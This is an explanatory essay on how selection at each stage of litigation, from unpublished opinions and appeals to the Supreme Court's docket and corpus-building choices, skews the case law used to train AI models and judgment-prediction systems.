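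The "unpublished" label spread because appeals grew much faster than the number of judges. Brown, Ford and colleagues (2021) report in *Is Unpublished Unequal?* that federal appeals judges handled about 57 filings each in 1960 and about 392 in 2005. In 1964 the courts' governing conference asked judges to publish only opinions of "general precedential value". The share of opinions that were unpublished reached 68 percent by 1990 and 82 percent in 2005, and has since leveled off at around 87 or 88 percent. Lawyers may cite any unpublished ruling issued since 2007, but no court has to follow it.

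Each circuit has its own criteria. The Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, Virginia and neighboring states, publishes an opinion only if it does at least one of the following:

- establishes, changes, clarifies or explains a rule of law
- involves a legal issue of continuing public interest
- criticizes existing law
- reviews the history of a rule in a way that earlier opinions have not
- resolves a conflict between panels, or creates one with another circuit

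An ordinary application of settled law does none of these things. Suppose an appeals court holds for the first time that a shopkeeper who leaves ice for six hours is negligent, and publishes the opinion. Over the next few years it decides forty more appeals in which the ice lay for two days, and publishes none of them because the rule already covers them. In the forty-second appeal, the shopkeeper was in hospital at the time, and the court publishes that opinion because it clarifies the rule. A reader of the published opinions would find one borderline case and one unusual excuse, but nothing about the forty shopkeepers who neglected the pavement.

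The Sixth Circuit's rules also tell judges to consider whether the opinion applies an established rule to a novel situation, whether a judge dissented, and whether the panel reversed the lower court. The first factor favors cases with unusual facts, and the second favors cases that divide judges. The third selects on outcome, because if two appeals have similar facts and only one succeeds, it favors publishing the successful one.

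These tests do little to limit judges' discretion, since almost any opinion "explains" a rule. The Eighth Circuit has no criteria. The First Circuit, in Boston, publishes by default and lets any judge on the panel insist on it, while the Eleventh, in Atlanta, leaves opinions unpublished by default unless a majority votes to publish. In the Seventh Circuit, in Chicago, cases with lawyers on both sides generally get an oral argument and then a published opinion, and other cases generally get neither.

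### Whose appeals become precedent

Brown and colleagues studied court data on more than 400,000 appeals decided from 2008 to 2018. The data don't include the text of the opinions, so the researchers also read a random sample of more than 1,400 unpublished opinions from six circuits. Publication rates differed greatly by type of case and litigant.

| Kind of appeal | Share with a published opinion |
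|---|---|
| Environmental cases | 59% |
| Civil cases that the United States began as plaintiff | 37.9% |
| All civil appeals | 17.4% |
| Immigration appeals | 6.3% |
| Cases about prison conditions | 6.1% |
| Prisoners' habeas corpus cases | 4.7% |
| Prisoners' civil rights cases | 3.5% |
| Appellants without a lawyer | 2.1% |

An environmental appeal was about 17 times as likely to produce a published opinion as a prisoner's civil rights appeal. For a corpus of published opinions, P(in corpus | x) therefore differs 17-fold between the two at this stage alone. Appellants with lawyers were more than twelve times as likely to get a published opinion as those without, which implies a publication rate of at least 25 percent for appellants with lawyers. If half of all appellants had no lawyer, those appellants would account for about 8 percent of the published opinions.

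Procedure explains some of the gap. A prisoner who challenges a conviction or detention through habeas corpus usually needs the court's permission to appeal, and when the court refuses, it nearly always does so in an unpublished ruling. Excluding these refusals raises the publication rate for habeas cases from 4.7 to 12.3 percent. People without lawyers may also bring more hopeless appeals. Brown and her co-authors do not claim that having no lawyer causes an appeal to go unpublished. Whatever the cause, a learner who uses published opinions to estimate how common each kind of case is will get the proportions wrong.

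Publication also varies with the judge. Varsava studied appeals court decisions from 2005 to 2017, concentrating on the six circuits where judges sign a substantial number of unpublished opinions. With other factors held constant, men's opinions were more likely to be published than women's, and white judges' opinions were more likely to be published than Black judges'. Graduates of the fourteen top-ranked law schools were also more likely to have their opinions published, and this advantage was larger for women than for men. Later courts cited opinions by women and by Black judges less often, but this difference disappeared once Varsava accounted for publication.

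The cause could be that these judges receive less important cases to write up, that colleagues undervalue their work, or that they bargain less successfully with the panel. This kind of data cannot separate these explanations, and Varsava describes the study as exploratory. Hoffman and his co-authors found no link between a trial judge's demographics and opinion writing, perhaps because a trial judge doesn't need colleagues to agree. For someone learning norms, the disparity matters most if the judges whose opinions go unpublished would have described conduct differently or weighed reasons differently. Varsava's results concern who writes precedent and don't settle whether those judges would have done so.

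### Rulings that reach no database

*Missing Decisions* (McAlister 2021) compared the courts' own counts of appeals decided on the merits with the number of decisions that searches of Westlaw, Lexis and Bloomberg Law returned. Over one twelve-month period, the courts reported about 34,000 merits decisions, and about 27 percent of them were missing from the databases. The gap was at least a quarter in most circuits, and the national figure reached 40 percent in some years. Lawyers and scholars had long assumed that unpublished appeals decisions were easy to find, and a Westlaw reference attorney once told researchers that any missing ones would probably be under seal.

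Labels are again the likely cause. If a panel calls its ruling an "opinion of the court", the text is free to the public and the databases pick it up. If it calls the ruling a "judgment", as the First Circuit often does, the text stays on PACER, which the databases don't routinely pay to access. The missing rulings seem to come disproportionately from cases involving people without lawyers, criminal defendants and noncitizens. Two of these groups already have very low publication rates in the data from Brown and her co-authors, so their rulings seem less likely both to be published and to appear in the databases at all.

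According to McAlister, about 88 percent of merits decisions are unpublished. If the major databases carry every published opinion, about 12 of every 100 decisions are published, 61 are unpublished but searchable, and 27 are in no major database. A corpus built from a commercial database would therefore contain about six times as many of these decisions as one limited to published opinions, but would still lack more than a quarter of them.

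In a 2022 response, *Missing Decisions and the United States Court of Appeals*, Rantanen points out that this method is limited because it relies on summary tables instead of individual dockets and leaves out the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals from the whole country. Rantanen's team went through that court's dockets. Of the 1,681 appeals filed there in 2015, 31 percent had no final document on the court's website. In most of these (23 percent of all appeals), the appellant had withdrawn the appeal or let it lapse. Only 16 appeals, about 1 percent of the total, had ended in an order on the merits that the court had not posted.

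The Federal Circuit posts nearly all its merits decisions on its website, but it rarely posts rulings on whether it can hear an appeal, such as dismissals for late filing or lack of jurisdiction. A learner could therefore pick up a good deal of patent law from the website but almost nothing about how strictly the court enforces its deadlines.

This shows how much the gap depends on each court's habits, but it doesn't refute McAlister, who counted only merits decisions and studied the other twelve courts. A count of individual dockets in those courts would be better evidence than a comparison of totals. A court's habits also change. The Federal Circuit's website had an order but no opinion or summary affirmance for 334 of the appeals filed in 2012, and for only seven of those filed in 2015. The court had mostly stopped posting orders, but a model trained on the site's contents might infer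 that it had almost stopped issuing them.

A posted decision may also contain very little. The Federal Circuit can affirm a judgment summarily, without giving any reasons. According to Rantanen's figures, it did so in more than a quarter of the appeals filed from 2008 to 2018 that ended in either an opinion or a summary affirmance.

### What the routine cases would add

The usual defense of leaving rulings unpublished is that they only repeat settled law. The Ninth Circuit made a version of this argument in *Hart v. Massanari* (2001), when it upheld its rule against citing unpublished decisions. The court reasoned that judges have to manage precedent to keep the law coherent, and that polishing every ruling would take time from the opinions that later courts must follow.

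Published opinions are mostly enough for someone who only wants to locate the decision standard. But they would not show that most shopkeepers who end up in an appeals court have broken the rule by a wide margin. The forty unpublished opinions about ice that lay for two days would show this. Estimating a base rate requires seeing how often similar cases recur, and a publication rule that excludes repetitive opinions removes that evidence by design.

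The effect on apparent success rates can be just as large. Suppose a court hears 200 appeals under some rule. In 190 of them, the appellant plainly loses under the rule, and the court does not publish its rulings. The other ten raise a possible exception, and the court publishes all ten rulings, five for each side. Appellants won 2.5 percent of all the appeals but 50 percent of the published ones. In the published opinions, the exception succeeds as often as it fails, so a model trained on them might advise people to rely on it.

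Not all the hidden rulings are routine. In *Jones v. Gelb*, Antonio Jones, a prisoner, said that a corrections officer had pepper-sprayed him several times while he sat on the ground with his arms and legs restrained, shortly after knee surgery. Jones had no lawyer on appeal. In March 2017 the First Circuit ruled that a jury could find the officer had acted maliciously, and it set aside a judgment that had protected the officer from trial. The court had to cite decisions from other circuits. McAlister thinks the ruling arguably made new law in the First Circuit, or at least clarified it, yet none of the three commercial databases carried it. A learner studying how guards may treat restrained prisoners from these databases would have missed a case that the prisoner won on appeal.

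McAlister doesn't suggest that most missing rulings are like this one. But panels have reasons to leave a difficult case unpublished. Brown and her co-authors mention judges who fear that a full explanation would make the precedents less clear or attract criticism, and judges who give up publication in a bargain to reach agreement. The number of close cases left unpublished for these reasons is unknown, so it would be unsafe to treat an unpublished ruling as a sign that the law was clear.

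Adding every unpublished ruling to a corpus would only partly fix this problem, because most of these rulings summarize the facts and reasoning very briefly. In 2008, for example, the Fifth Circuit used a single sentence to affirm the judgment in a suit against the Texas Department of Transportation. A learner could tell from that sentence that the appellant lost, but not what anyone in the case had done.

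## Appeal records: which cases reach higher courts

Almost all binding precedent comes from appeals. No other judge has to follow a federal trial judge's ruling, but a Supreme Court decision on federal law binds every court in the country. A learner therefore gets most legal rules from cases that the losing side chose to appeal.

### From filing to precedent

U.S. Courts counted 303,563 new civil cases and 79,129 new criminal defendants in federal trial courts in the year ending September 2025. It also counted 22,812 civil and 9,392 criminal appeals from those courts, equal to about 7.5 percent of the civil cases and 12 percent of the criminal defendants. These rates are rough because many of the appeals came from cases filed in earlier years. They are close to an old guess by the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn, quoted by Hoffman and colleagues, that for every thousand cases that reach an appeals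 court, ten or twenty thousand go unappealed.

The table adds figures from the Supreme Court's *2025 Year End Report on the Federal Judiciary* (2025), which cover its term from July 2024 to June 2025.

| Stage | Number in one year |
|---|---|
| New civil cases and criminal defendants in federal trial courts | 382,692 |
| Appeals from those courts | 32,204 |
| Appeals court decisions on the merits, including appeals from agencies | 24,318 |
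| Published appeals court decisions | 3,432 |
| Cases argued in the Supreme Court | 73 |
| Signed Supreme Court opinions | 56 |

The appeals courts published fewer than one decision for every hundred trial court filings, and the Supreme Court issued one signed opinion for every 6,800. The appeals courts supply about 98 percent of new federal precedents by number. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026) notes that they often make the final decision on the law in their regions. New appeals of all kinds rose from 41,824 that year to about 44,200 in the year ending June 2026, according to U.S. Courts.

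In *Plaintiphobia in State Courts?*, Eisenberg and Heise (2009) followed 8,038 state-court civil trials in 46 large counties. The losing side appealed about 12 percent of the verdicts, but only 549 appeals, equal to 7 percent of the trials, reached a conclusion. These percentages leave out the many lawsuits that never went to trial, so they are not comparable with the federal ones.

### Who appeals

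A party who settles normally gives up the chance to appeal. *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges* (Hübert 2019) reports that 70 percent of federal trial court cases ended without a final judgment between 1996 and 2016. If that still holds, perhaps one final judgment in four leads to an appeal.

A company that must pay its own lawyers seldom has good reason to appeal over $20,000. A convicted defendant has liberty at stake and usually a lawyer at public expense, so even a weak appeal is worthwhile. Prosecutors generally cannot appeal an acquittal. Appeals about criminal verdicts therefore follow convictions, and conduct that a jury excused rarely appears in them.

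People appeal more often when their liberty is at stake, as prisoners' petitions show. Appeals in these cases equaled about 16 percent of the year's new petitions, compared with 6 percent for other civil cases. According to U.S. Courts, appeals courts reversed in 4.7 percent of prisoner cases and 11.5 percent of other civil cases, counting only those in which the federal government was not a party. Much of the gap comes from counting refusals of permission to appeal as decisions on the merits. Without those refusals, the prisoners' reversal rate rises to 8.8 percent.

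The reversal rate in criminal appeals was 7.5 percent, but only 5.4 percent without the D.C. Circuit, which reversed in 153 of 176 criminal cases. This was probably because of the January 2025 pardons of people prosecuted over the attack on the Capitol. If so, the D.C. reversals were not rulings that the defendants had behaved lawfully.

People without lawyers filed 62 percent of civil appeals, and 47 percent when prisoners' petitions are excluded. By Hübert's count, only about a quarter of new federal civil cases in 2016 had a plaintiff without a lawyer. Being unable to afford a lawyer doesn't keep people from appealing, but it probably hurts their chances of arguing the appeal well, and their appeals very seldom become published precedent.

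Money may even affect cases that nobody appeals. In Hübert's model, unbiased trial judges dislike being reversed, and a losing party with more resources is more likely to find and prove a judge's mistake. Suppose a judge thinks the injured walker has a 55 percent chance of being in the right. If the judge rules for her, the ruling has a 45 percent chance of being wrong, and the shop's insurer would expose a mistake 80 percent of the time, so the risk of reversal is 36 percent. If the judge rules for the shop, the ruling has a 55 percent chance of being wrong, but the walker can afford only a modest appeal and would expose a mistake 30 percent of the time, so the risk is 16.5 percent. A judge who cared enough about reversal would rule for the shop. Hübert's model shows that this can happen but can't measure how often it does.

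### Why defendants win more of their appeals

Clermont and Eisenberg, in *Plaintiphobia in the Appellate Courts*, found that defendants had a substantial advantage over plaintiffs in federal civil appeals. The advantage remained after they accounted for the case's type and complexity, the amount at stake, and whether a judge or a jury had decided it. They concluded that appellate judges probably believe, wrongly, that trial courts favor plaintiffs.

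The state data show a similar gap. Appeals courts reversed 41.5 percent of the trial outcomes that defendants appealed and 21.5 percent of those that plaintiffs appealed. They also reversed jury trials somewhat more often than trials decided by a judge, 33.7 percent compared with 27.5 percent.

Edwards, a judge on the D.C. Circuit, and Elliott said the accusation of bias was speculation. Plaintiffs usually carry the burden of proof at trial, so a plaintiff who failed to persuade the jury has a harder case to make on appeal than a defendant who can point to a gap in the plaintiff's proof.

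Eisenberg and Farber offer two selection-based explanations in *Why do Plaintiffs Lose Appeals?*. Losing plaintiffs may be more willing than losing defendants to appeal regardless of merit, so more of their appeals would be weak. Or plaintiffs may take many cases to trial that they ought to lose. Suppose plaintiffs deserve to win 300 of 1,000 trials, and trial courts wrongly decide 10 percent of the cases each side should win. Plaintiffs then win 340 trials, 70 of them wrongly, while defendants win 660, 30 of them wrongly. If every loser appeals and the appeals court corrects every mistake, defendants succeed in 21 percent of their appeals and plaintiffs in 5 percent, even though no judge is biased.

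Because of this arithmetic, the gap in reversal rates is weak evidence of prejudice. Clermont and Eisenberg's controls help, but they cannot measure how many plaintiffs deserved to win. The gap is also poor evidence about the law itself, as are win rates at trial.

### Cases the Supreme Court chooses

The Supreme Court can refuse almost any case. Official figures for the year ending September 2025 list 2,600 petitions from federal appeals courts as closed, of which the Court granted 113, or 4.3 percent. The justices look for important questions and for "circuit splits", in which regional appeals courts have read the same law differently. They also pick cases in which they suspect the lower court was wrong. During the twentieth century, the Court reversed about 60 percent of the decisions it reviewed, while federal appeals courts reversed in about 30 percent of their published decisions.

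The Fourth Circuit's reversal rate can mislead because it covers only cases the Supreme Court chose to review. According to Bloomberg Law's *Fourth Circuit Loses at Supreme Court With Every Ruling Reversed* (2025), the justices reversed every Fourth Circuit ruling they reviewed that term. Over roughly the same period, they granted 17 petitions from that court and denied 296. A denial leaves the lower court's ruling in place without endorsing it, so nobody knows how many of the 296 the justices would have reversed.

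Political disagreement also affects which cases the Supreme Court hears. *Ideology and Circuit Splits* found that the Court was more likely to resolve a circuit split if the question divided judges along ideological lines, and that the justices' own votes were more polarized on such questions. *Setting the Supreme Court's Policy Agenda* argues that the justices favor these questions because they want to make policy. The law professor Vladeck complains that most studies of the justices' votes ignore their control over which cases they decide. A learner who took the Court's cases as typical would think law is much more political than it is in the average lawsuit.

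### A simulation with a known rule

Researchers usually can't check how far case selection has misled them, because they don't know what rule a court would apply to the cases it refuses. In *Case Selection and the Study of Judicial Politics*, Kastellec and Lax (2008) avoided this problem by inventing a fixed rule for deciding whether a police search was lawful. They gave the rule to an imaginary Supreme Court, let the court choose its cases in various ways, and tried to recover the rule from the chosen cases alone.

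Their material was a random sample of published appeals decisions on searches from 1960 to 1990, which they copied ten times to make 12,610 cases. Each fact about a search had a weight, and the weights of the facts present added up to a score, s. In shortened form,

s = 1.97 − 2.77 × home + 1.73 × warrant + 1.37 × exception + …

P(search upheld) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Each fact counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if not. "Exception" means the law excused the police from needing a warrant. If the search of a home is the only fact present, the score is −0.80 and the chance that the Court upholds the search is 31 percent. If an exception is also present, the chance rises to 64 percent.

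Kastellec and Lax simulated an outcome for every case based on its probability, and in these simulated outcomes the Court upheld about 75 percent of the searches. They then selected 300 cases, about 120 using one selection strategy and the rest at random. They estimated the weights from these cases with logistic regression, the standard statistical method for such a formula, and predicted the outcomes of all the other cases. They repeated this 1,000 times for each strategy.

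"Close" cases had a 45 to 55 percent chance of being upheld. "Anomalous" cases looked clear on their facts but were decided the other way, as if a factor outside the usual list had affected the decision. The table gives median results.

| How the Court chose the 120 cases | Other cases predicted wrongly | Searches struck down in the sample (true share: 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 19% | 25% |
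| Close cases | 18% | 36% |
| Anomalous cases of both kinds | 30% | about 35% |
| Anomalous cases in which the search was struck down | 53% | 55% |

Someone who ignored the facts and always guessed "upheld" would have been wrong only 25 percent of the time. In the last two rows, predictions based on studying the Court's decisions were wrong more often than that.

The imaginary Court chose close cases by their facts, so the outcomes were still the ones that such facts generally produce. Under this kind of selection, called covariate shift, the sample is misleading about how often searches are unlawful but still predicts individual cases about as well as a random sample. The Court chose anomalous cases for their surprising results, which is selection on outcome. Searching a home actually lowered the chance of being upheld by about 40 percentage points, but with anomalous cases of both kinds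 in the sample, the median estimate was a rise of 3.5 points. Some of the most distorted estimates also had the smallest margins of error, so a researcher would have trusted them more.

The systematic error disappeared when the sample was random or included every case. Predictions from a random sample of 300 cases were still wrong 19 percent of the time, because chance partly determined the outcomes, and the less important facts often went undetected. Close cases gave equally good predictions but were less useful for identifying which facts mattered.

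Kastellec and Lax used these results to question a study by David Klein and Robert Hume, which had estimated the Supreme Court's rule from its decisions and concluded that appeals courts disobeyed it in 21 percent of search cases. Perfectly obedient courts would have seemed to disobey in 19 percent of cases even if the Supreme Court had chosen its docket at random. In 42 percent of the supposed disobedience, the appeals judges had also gone against their own political leanings, which a faulty estimate of the rule explains better than defiance does.

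The simulation shows how large the distortion could be, but its actual size depends on how the justices choose cases. Kastellec and Lax selected more than half of each sample at random, which probably understates the distortion. But the anomalies in their simulation were also random, while a real opinion usually explains why an apparently clear case came out differently. They suggest that reading opinions more closely might avoid some of the problem. A model that learns from the full text has an advantage here over a regression on a list of facts.

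### What "affirmed" means

At trial, the question might be whether a shopkeeper took reasonable care, but an appeals court usually decides whether the trial court made a mistake serious enough to undo its judgment. The answer depends on the standard of review, which sets how much the appeals court defers to the earlier decision. Appellate judges decide questions of law afresh. They accept a trial judge's findings of fact unless these are clearly wrong, and they let a jury's verdict stand if a reasonable jury could have reached it on the evidence.

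An appeals court can correctly affirm opposite results for the same conduct. Suppose the law requires reasonable care, with no fixed number of hours, and judges try 100 cases in which walkers sued shopkeepers who left ice for five hours. The judges find 70 of the shopkeepers careless and 30 careful. Insurers pay the 70 judgments without appealing. Ten of the 30 losing walkers appeal, and the appeals court affirms each time because the finding was not clearly wrong. Every appellate opinion about a five-hour delay therefore affirms a win for the shopkeeper. A learner might conclude that five hours is acceptable, although most of the trial judges thought it careless. The ten opinions establish only that a judge may find a five-hour delay reasonable.

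An appeals court may also affirm while condemning what someone did. It can hold that the police searched a house illegally but let the conviction stand because the other evidence was overwhelming. It can also refuse to consider a good argument because the lawyer didn't raise it at trial. The official count of affirmances is ambiguous too, because federal statistics include decisions "affirmed in part and reversed in part."

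A label such as "affirmed" also doesn't always show who finally won. *Conclusion* (Cartwright, 1975), an essay on using reported cases to study disputes, describes a dispute in Illinois that began when the New York Central Railroad changed its freight charges there in 1933. A state commission ruled for the local businesses in 1939 and for the railroad in 1940. A court set aside the second ruling in 1942, and a higher court affirmed that decision, sending the dispute back to the commission. The commission ruled for the businesses again in 1947, and the parties were still in court in 1950. A learner who found only the affirmance from the 1940s would know who won that round, but not how the dispute ended.

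## What the case collections used to train AI contain

Selection at every stage from the injury to the appeal affects which cases are available for a training corpus. Copyright, privacy rules, file formats and download limits then exclude more of them.

### Where American opinions come from

Much of the digitized American case law comes from printed law reports. Between 2013 and 2018, Harvard's law library worked with Ravel Law, a legal start-up, to scan about 40 million pages of court decisions. Harvard Law School Library's *Caselaw Access Project* reports that the scans contain more than 6.7 million cases from 360 years. The collection is far from a complete record of court cases, since the federal trial courts alone now take in as many new civil cases and criminal defendants in about 18 years.

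According to a guide from NYU Libraries, the Caselaw Access Project covers every volume that an American court designated as an official report, with cases dating from 1658 to 2018. The project's *What data do we have?* explains that this rule excludes most lower court decisions, as well as the parties' filings, exhibits and unpublished orders. The scanned collection is therefore probably mostly appellate, and only about one in eight of the federal appeals decided on the merits today would qualify for it. The scans also lack recent cases from Illinois, Arkansas, New Mexico and North Carolina, where the official version is digital. Duke Law's *Free Access to US Case Law* (2024) adds that the research service Fastcase supplied the text of cases up to 2020.

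CourtListener, an archive run by the nonprofit Free Law Project, collects opinions from many federal and state courts, including some that the courts label unpublished. It is the source of "FreeLaw", the case-law portion of a general training set called the Pile. Henderson and colleagues copied all of CourtListener's opinions into Pile of Law, where the opinions account for about 4.5 million documents and 31 percent of the text. CourtListener can hold only what courts post or people share, so it probably lacks many of the appeals rulings that McAlister could not find in commercial databases.

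Pile of Law also contains about two million documents from court dockets, including briefs, exhibits and interim rulings. The briefs are valuable because they preserve the losing side's arguments in its own words. But the docket documents go back only to 2018, because CourtListener limited how fast Henderson and colleagues could download them. They come from RECAP, an archive that relies heavily on PACER users sharing filings they have paid for. People mostly pay for documents in cases that interest them, so famous and hard-fought lawsuits are probably overrepresented.

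The agency decisions in Pile of Law show how strongly release rules can shape a corpus. The corpus has 840,000 decisions on veterans' benefits but only about 2,200 on immigration. The Board of Veterans' Appeals releases its decisions under pseudonyms, while the immigration board publishes only some of its decisions, as precedents. Federal rules also keep asylum applications, other applications for immigration relief, and Social Security disability claims private. A learner who took these proportions at face value would think that disabled veterans dispute government decisions far more often than immigrants do.

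| Collection | Size | Courts and period | Unpublished opinions | Parties' filings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caselaw Access Project (scans) | 6.7 million cases | American courts with official reports, 1658–2018 | Left out | Left out |
| CourtListener opinions in Pile of Law | 4.5 million documents | Many federal and state courts | Some | None |
| Pile of Law as a whole | 256 GB from 35 sources | Mostly American courts and agencies | Some | Included, mostly from 2018 on |
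| Cambridge Law Corpus | 258,146 cases | 53 British courts and tribunals, 16th century to 2020 | Whatever the makers could lawfully obtain | None |

*The KL3M Data Project* (2025) extends this coverage with an open collection that includes court dockets, contracts, patents, congressional hearings and a database of more than 3.2 million government web pages. A model trained on its dockets could at least learn what kinds of lawsuit settle without an opinion.

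The Free Law Project has also begun scanning case law itself. *Free Law Project is Scanning America's Case Law* (Price, 2026) reported in April that the project aimed to scan 2.5 million pages by the fall. At Harvard's average of about six pages a case, that would be roughly 400,000 cases. If the pages come from official reports, they will fill gaps in the years covered but, like the older scans, will include only opinions selected for publication.

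### A British corpus and its missing judgments

Pile of Law has few British cases, partly because the main free archive of British and Irish judgments forbids users to store copies. *The Cambridge Law Corpus* (Östling, Sargeant and colleagues, 2023) avoids this restriction by using files from a legal technology company, CourtCorrect. It excludes European judgments and those from the courts of Scotland and Northern Ireland, which have separate legal systems. Only researchers with ethical clearance can use the corpus, and anyone can ask the team to remove a case.

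British courts do not report all their decisions, so nobody knows how many are missing. Östling and colleagues write that their corpus "cannot claim to be comprehensive or representative". It includes cases from county courts up to the Supreme Court, but the mix depends on which courts and tribunals release written judgments. The tribunals for value-added tax and customs duties supply 3,675 cases, including 12 about landfill tax. A claim over a fall outside an English shop would normally go to a county court, but few county court judgments reach any archive.

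The mix of courts affects the wording a learner sees as well as the subjects. The Cambridge team trained language models to find the sentences in which judges state the result. When the training and test cases came from a random mix of courts, one model correctly found 82 percent of these sentences. When the test cases came from courts largely absent from training, two other models found only 51 and 54 percent. Some of the drop may come from the change of model, but the team concluded that judges in different courts word their rulings very differently. A learner trained mostly on one kind of court may therefore misread rulings from another.

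### Datasets for predicting judgments

Researchers who want to predict court decisions mostly use smaller datasets, each drawn from a court with its own way of filtering cases. They often choose the European Court of Human Rights because its judgments are public and follow a regular format. But the Court rejects the great majority of applications as inadmissible, usually without a full judgment, and it finds a violation in most of the judgments it issues. A dataset of those judgments therefore contains little information about the typical application.

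*The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* (Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues, 2024) explains a further problem with the usual way of labeling these cases. The model reads the facts and marks each article of the human rights convention 1 if the state violated it and 0 if not. Suppose a prisoner alleges violations of the right to life and the right to a fair trial, and wins only on the second. The right to life gets a 0, but so does freedom of religion, which nobody mentioned. The label therefore doesn't distinguish conduct that the Court examined and found lawful from conduct that never came up. A model can also score well by recognizing what a case is about, without learning what separates lawful conduct from a violation.

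High scores can be just as misleading for the United States Supreme Court. In 2017, Daniel Katz and his co-authors predicted its decisions with 70 percent accuracy, using details such as the date, the judges' names and the result in the lower court. Always guessing "reverse" would have scored only about ten points lower over the twentieth century, because the justices tend to take cases they want to overturn.

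Chinese courts produce far more judgments, and researchers have built very large datasets from the national website where courts post them. The site has never been complete. Courts withhold some categories, including juvenile criminal records, and they posted far fewer new judgments after 2020. Researchers can't assume that the missing judgments resemble the posted ones, because officials decide what to release.

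Selection between courts can also make an administrative detail misleading. More serious Chinese cases go to higher courts, so in *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) examine whether a model would predict a harsher sentence simply because a higher court was hearing the case. They took 1,100 judicial documents and changed one detail at a time, producing 177,100 versions of the facts. They had to add some details, such as the defendant's sexual orientation or whether the trial was open to the public, because the original records often omitted them. A model can't learn from a corpus how much weight judges gave to a fact that the corpus seldom records.

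Some legal datasets contain questions that already assume the outcome. Valvoda and colleagues found that 16,604 of the 26,365 questions in a Chinese question-answering dataset were about analyzing a case, mostly by inferring which crime someone had committed. One question is what crimes Alice and Bob committed by bringing counterfeit money into China. A model trained only on such questions would have few examples in which the right answer is that nobody broke the law.

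The dataset in *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) consists entirely of appeals. It contains 10,306 disputes over where children should live after their parents separate, from all 36 French courts of appeal between 2007 and 2017. French courts decide about 100,000 such cases a year, so the dataset covers less than 1 percent of the cases decided over that period. The judges placed the child with the mother in 67 percent of the rulings, with the father in 22 percent and with both in 10 percent. Parents who are content with shared custody have no reason to appeal, so it may well be more common among the cases outside the dataset.

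Zambrano warns that the source database may be incomplete but argues that the gaps are unlikely to bias the results, because most judges' decisions form an unbroken sequence over time. This somewhat eases the concern about missing appeals, but it can't show whether appeals resemble the other custody cases. Zambrano also dropped 966 rulings with rarer outcomes so that three categories would cover the rest. This simplifies the prediction task, but a model trained on the remaining rulings would have no examples of the other outcomes judges sometimes choose.

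### Facts written after the result

Even a complete set of judgments would be flawed because of how judges write. Valvoda and colleagues point out that a judge describes the facts after deciding the case, as part of the argument for the decision. A judgment against the shopkeeper may dwell on the two customers who warned him about the ice. If he had won, the judge might have begun with the salt he spread that morning and mentioned the warnings briefly or not at all. A model that "predicts" the result from either account is partly recovering it from the judge's choice of facts.

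The precedents a judge cites are also a selective sample. Researchers often train models to find related cases by hiding the citations in a judgment and asking the model to guess them. Valvoda and colleagues object that the judge probably cited the cases that supported the decision and left out some that the loser relied on. The model then learns which precedents helped the winning side, even though the loser's precedents may have been equally close to the facts.

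Masha Medvedeva and Pauline McBride argued in 2023 that few studies of "legal judgment prediction" actually forecast future judgments. In an earlier study, Medvedeva and other colleagues found that models trained on documents the European Court of Human Rights produced before judgment did worse than models trained on the judgments themselves. Part of that difference may have arisen because early documents can lack legally relevant information that emerges later.

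*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in British employment tribunals, where workers bring claims over matters such as unfair dismissal and unpaid wages. Shortcut learning means a model scores well by picking up clues that have nothing to do with the task it is meant to learn. The dataset had 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments. Workers won 39.5 percent of the claims and lost 48.8 percent, and the rest had another outcome, such as an order for more evidence.

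For each claim, the models received a short description, such as "discrimination due to age", and a summary of the facts averaging about 80 words or word fragments. A language model had written the summaries from the judgments, with instructions to leave out the result. Another language model labeled the outcomes of 32,030 claims for training, and human experts labeled the 1,128 test claims. Watson and colleagues scored each model with macro-F1, which averages its scores for identifying each of the three outcomes. A perfect score is 100, and rare outcomes count as much as common ones.

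The best models scored about 62, while two legal experts who saw the same short texts averaged about 51. The models' higher score may partly reflect language that gave away the result. Experts found such language in 289 of the test claims, and nearly all the trained models did better on those claims than on the others.

To see how much such language mattered, the researchers used a simple model that relied on 5,000 three-word phrases. A language model picked out 200 that might reveal the result, including "claimant failed to". The table shows the simple model's performance with and without those phrases.

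| Phrases available to the model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 phrases | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 suspected giveaways | 56.07 |
| All in training, giveaways hidden in the test | 60.85 |
| Giveaways removed before training | 61.62 |

Using the 200 phrases was enough to outscore the experts, but removing them before training lowered the model's score by less than one point. Watson and colleagues conclude that models rely on shortcuts when these are available but also learn something useful from the rest of the text. They recommend checking judgments for giveaways before using them, rather than abandoning them.

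The first conclusion is sound, but the second is weaker because the list of giveaways was unreliable. A law professor who classified 30 of the phrases agreed with the language model on only 53 percent of them, and a doctoral candidate agreed on 67 percent. Some giveaways must have stayed in the text that was supposed to be free of them. The list also seems to include phrases that don't reveal the result. For example, "unauthorised deduction from" begins an ordinary name for a claim over unpaid wages, which a worker would use before anyone knew the result. A model that used this phrase may only have learned that wage claims often succeed.

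Removing phrases such as "failed to" also can't restore what the judge left out. If a judgment omits the employer's best evidence because the tribunal did not believe it, the text is still one-sided without those phrases. And the dataset contains no settled claims, so even a model that used no shortcuts would learn only about disputes that reached a decision.

Sargeant and Magnusson, who helped make the Cambridge corpus, survey the types of bias in case law data in general, their sources and their possible effects in *Bias in Legal Data for Generative AI*. They argue that the growing supply of legal text makes it more urgent to examine that text critically. This seems right, because each addition to the larger corpora depended mainly on what was easy to obtain.

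### What outsiders cannot check

Developers of leading AI models rarely disclose which legal texts they train on, how often they repeat them or what they filter out. Outsiders can audit the open collections but can't tell how much a particular commercial model learned from each.

Those models also learn about law from ordinary web pages, including statutes, guides for tenants and arguments on forums. This text is selected differently from court opinions. Pile of Law includes some of it, from two Reddit forums where people ask for legal advice. A question about a neighbor's tree can appear there even if nobody ever calls a lawyer. But Henderson and colleagues kept only threads without profanity in which at least one answer had a score above eight, which favors popular answers that may be legally wrong. Text like this could partly make up for the disputes missing from court opinions, but nobody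 outside the companies can measure by how much.

Filters for offensive language may remove more opinions. C4, a widely used collection of web text, was filtered with a list of forbidden words. Judges in discrimination cases often quote a supervisor's insults in full because the insults are the evidence, so such a filter could remove opinions that condemn them.

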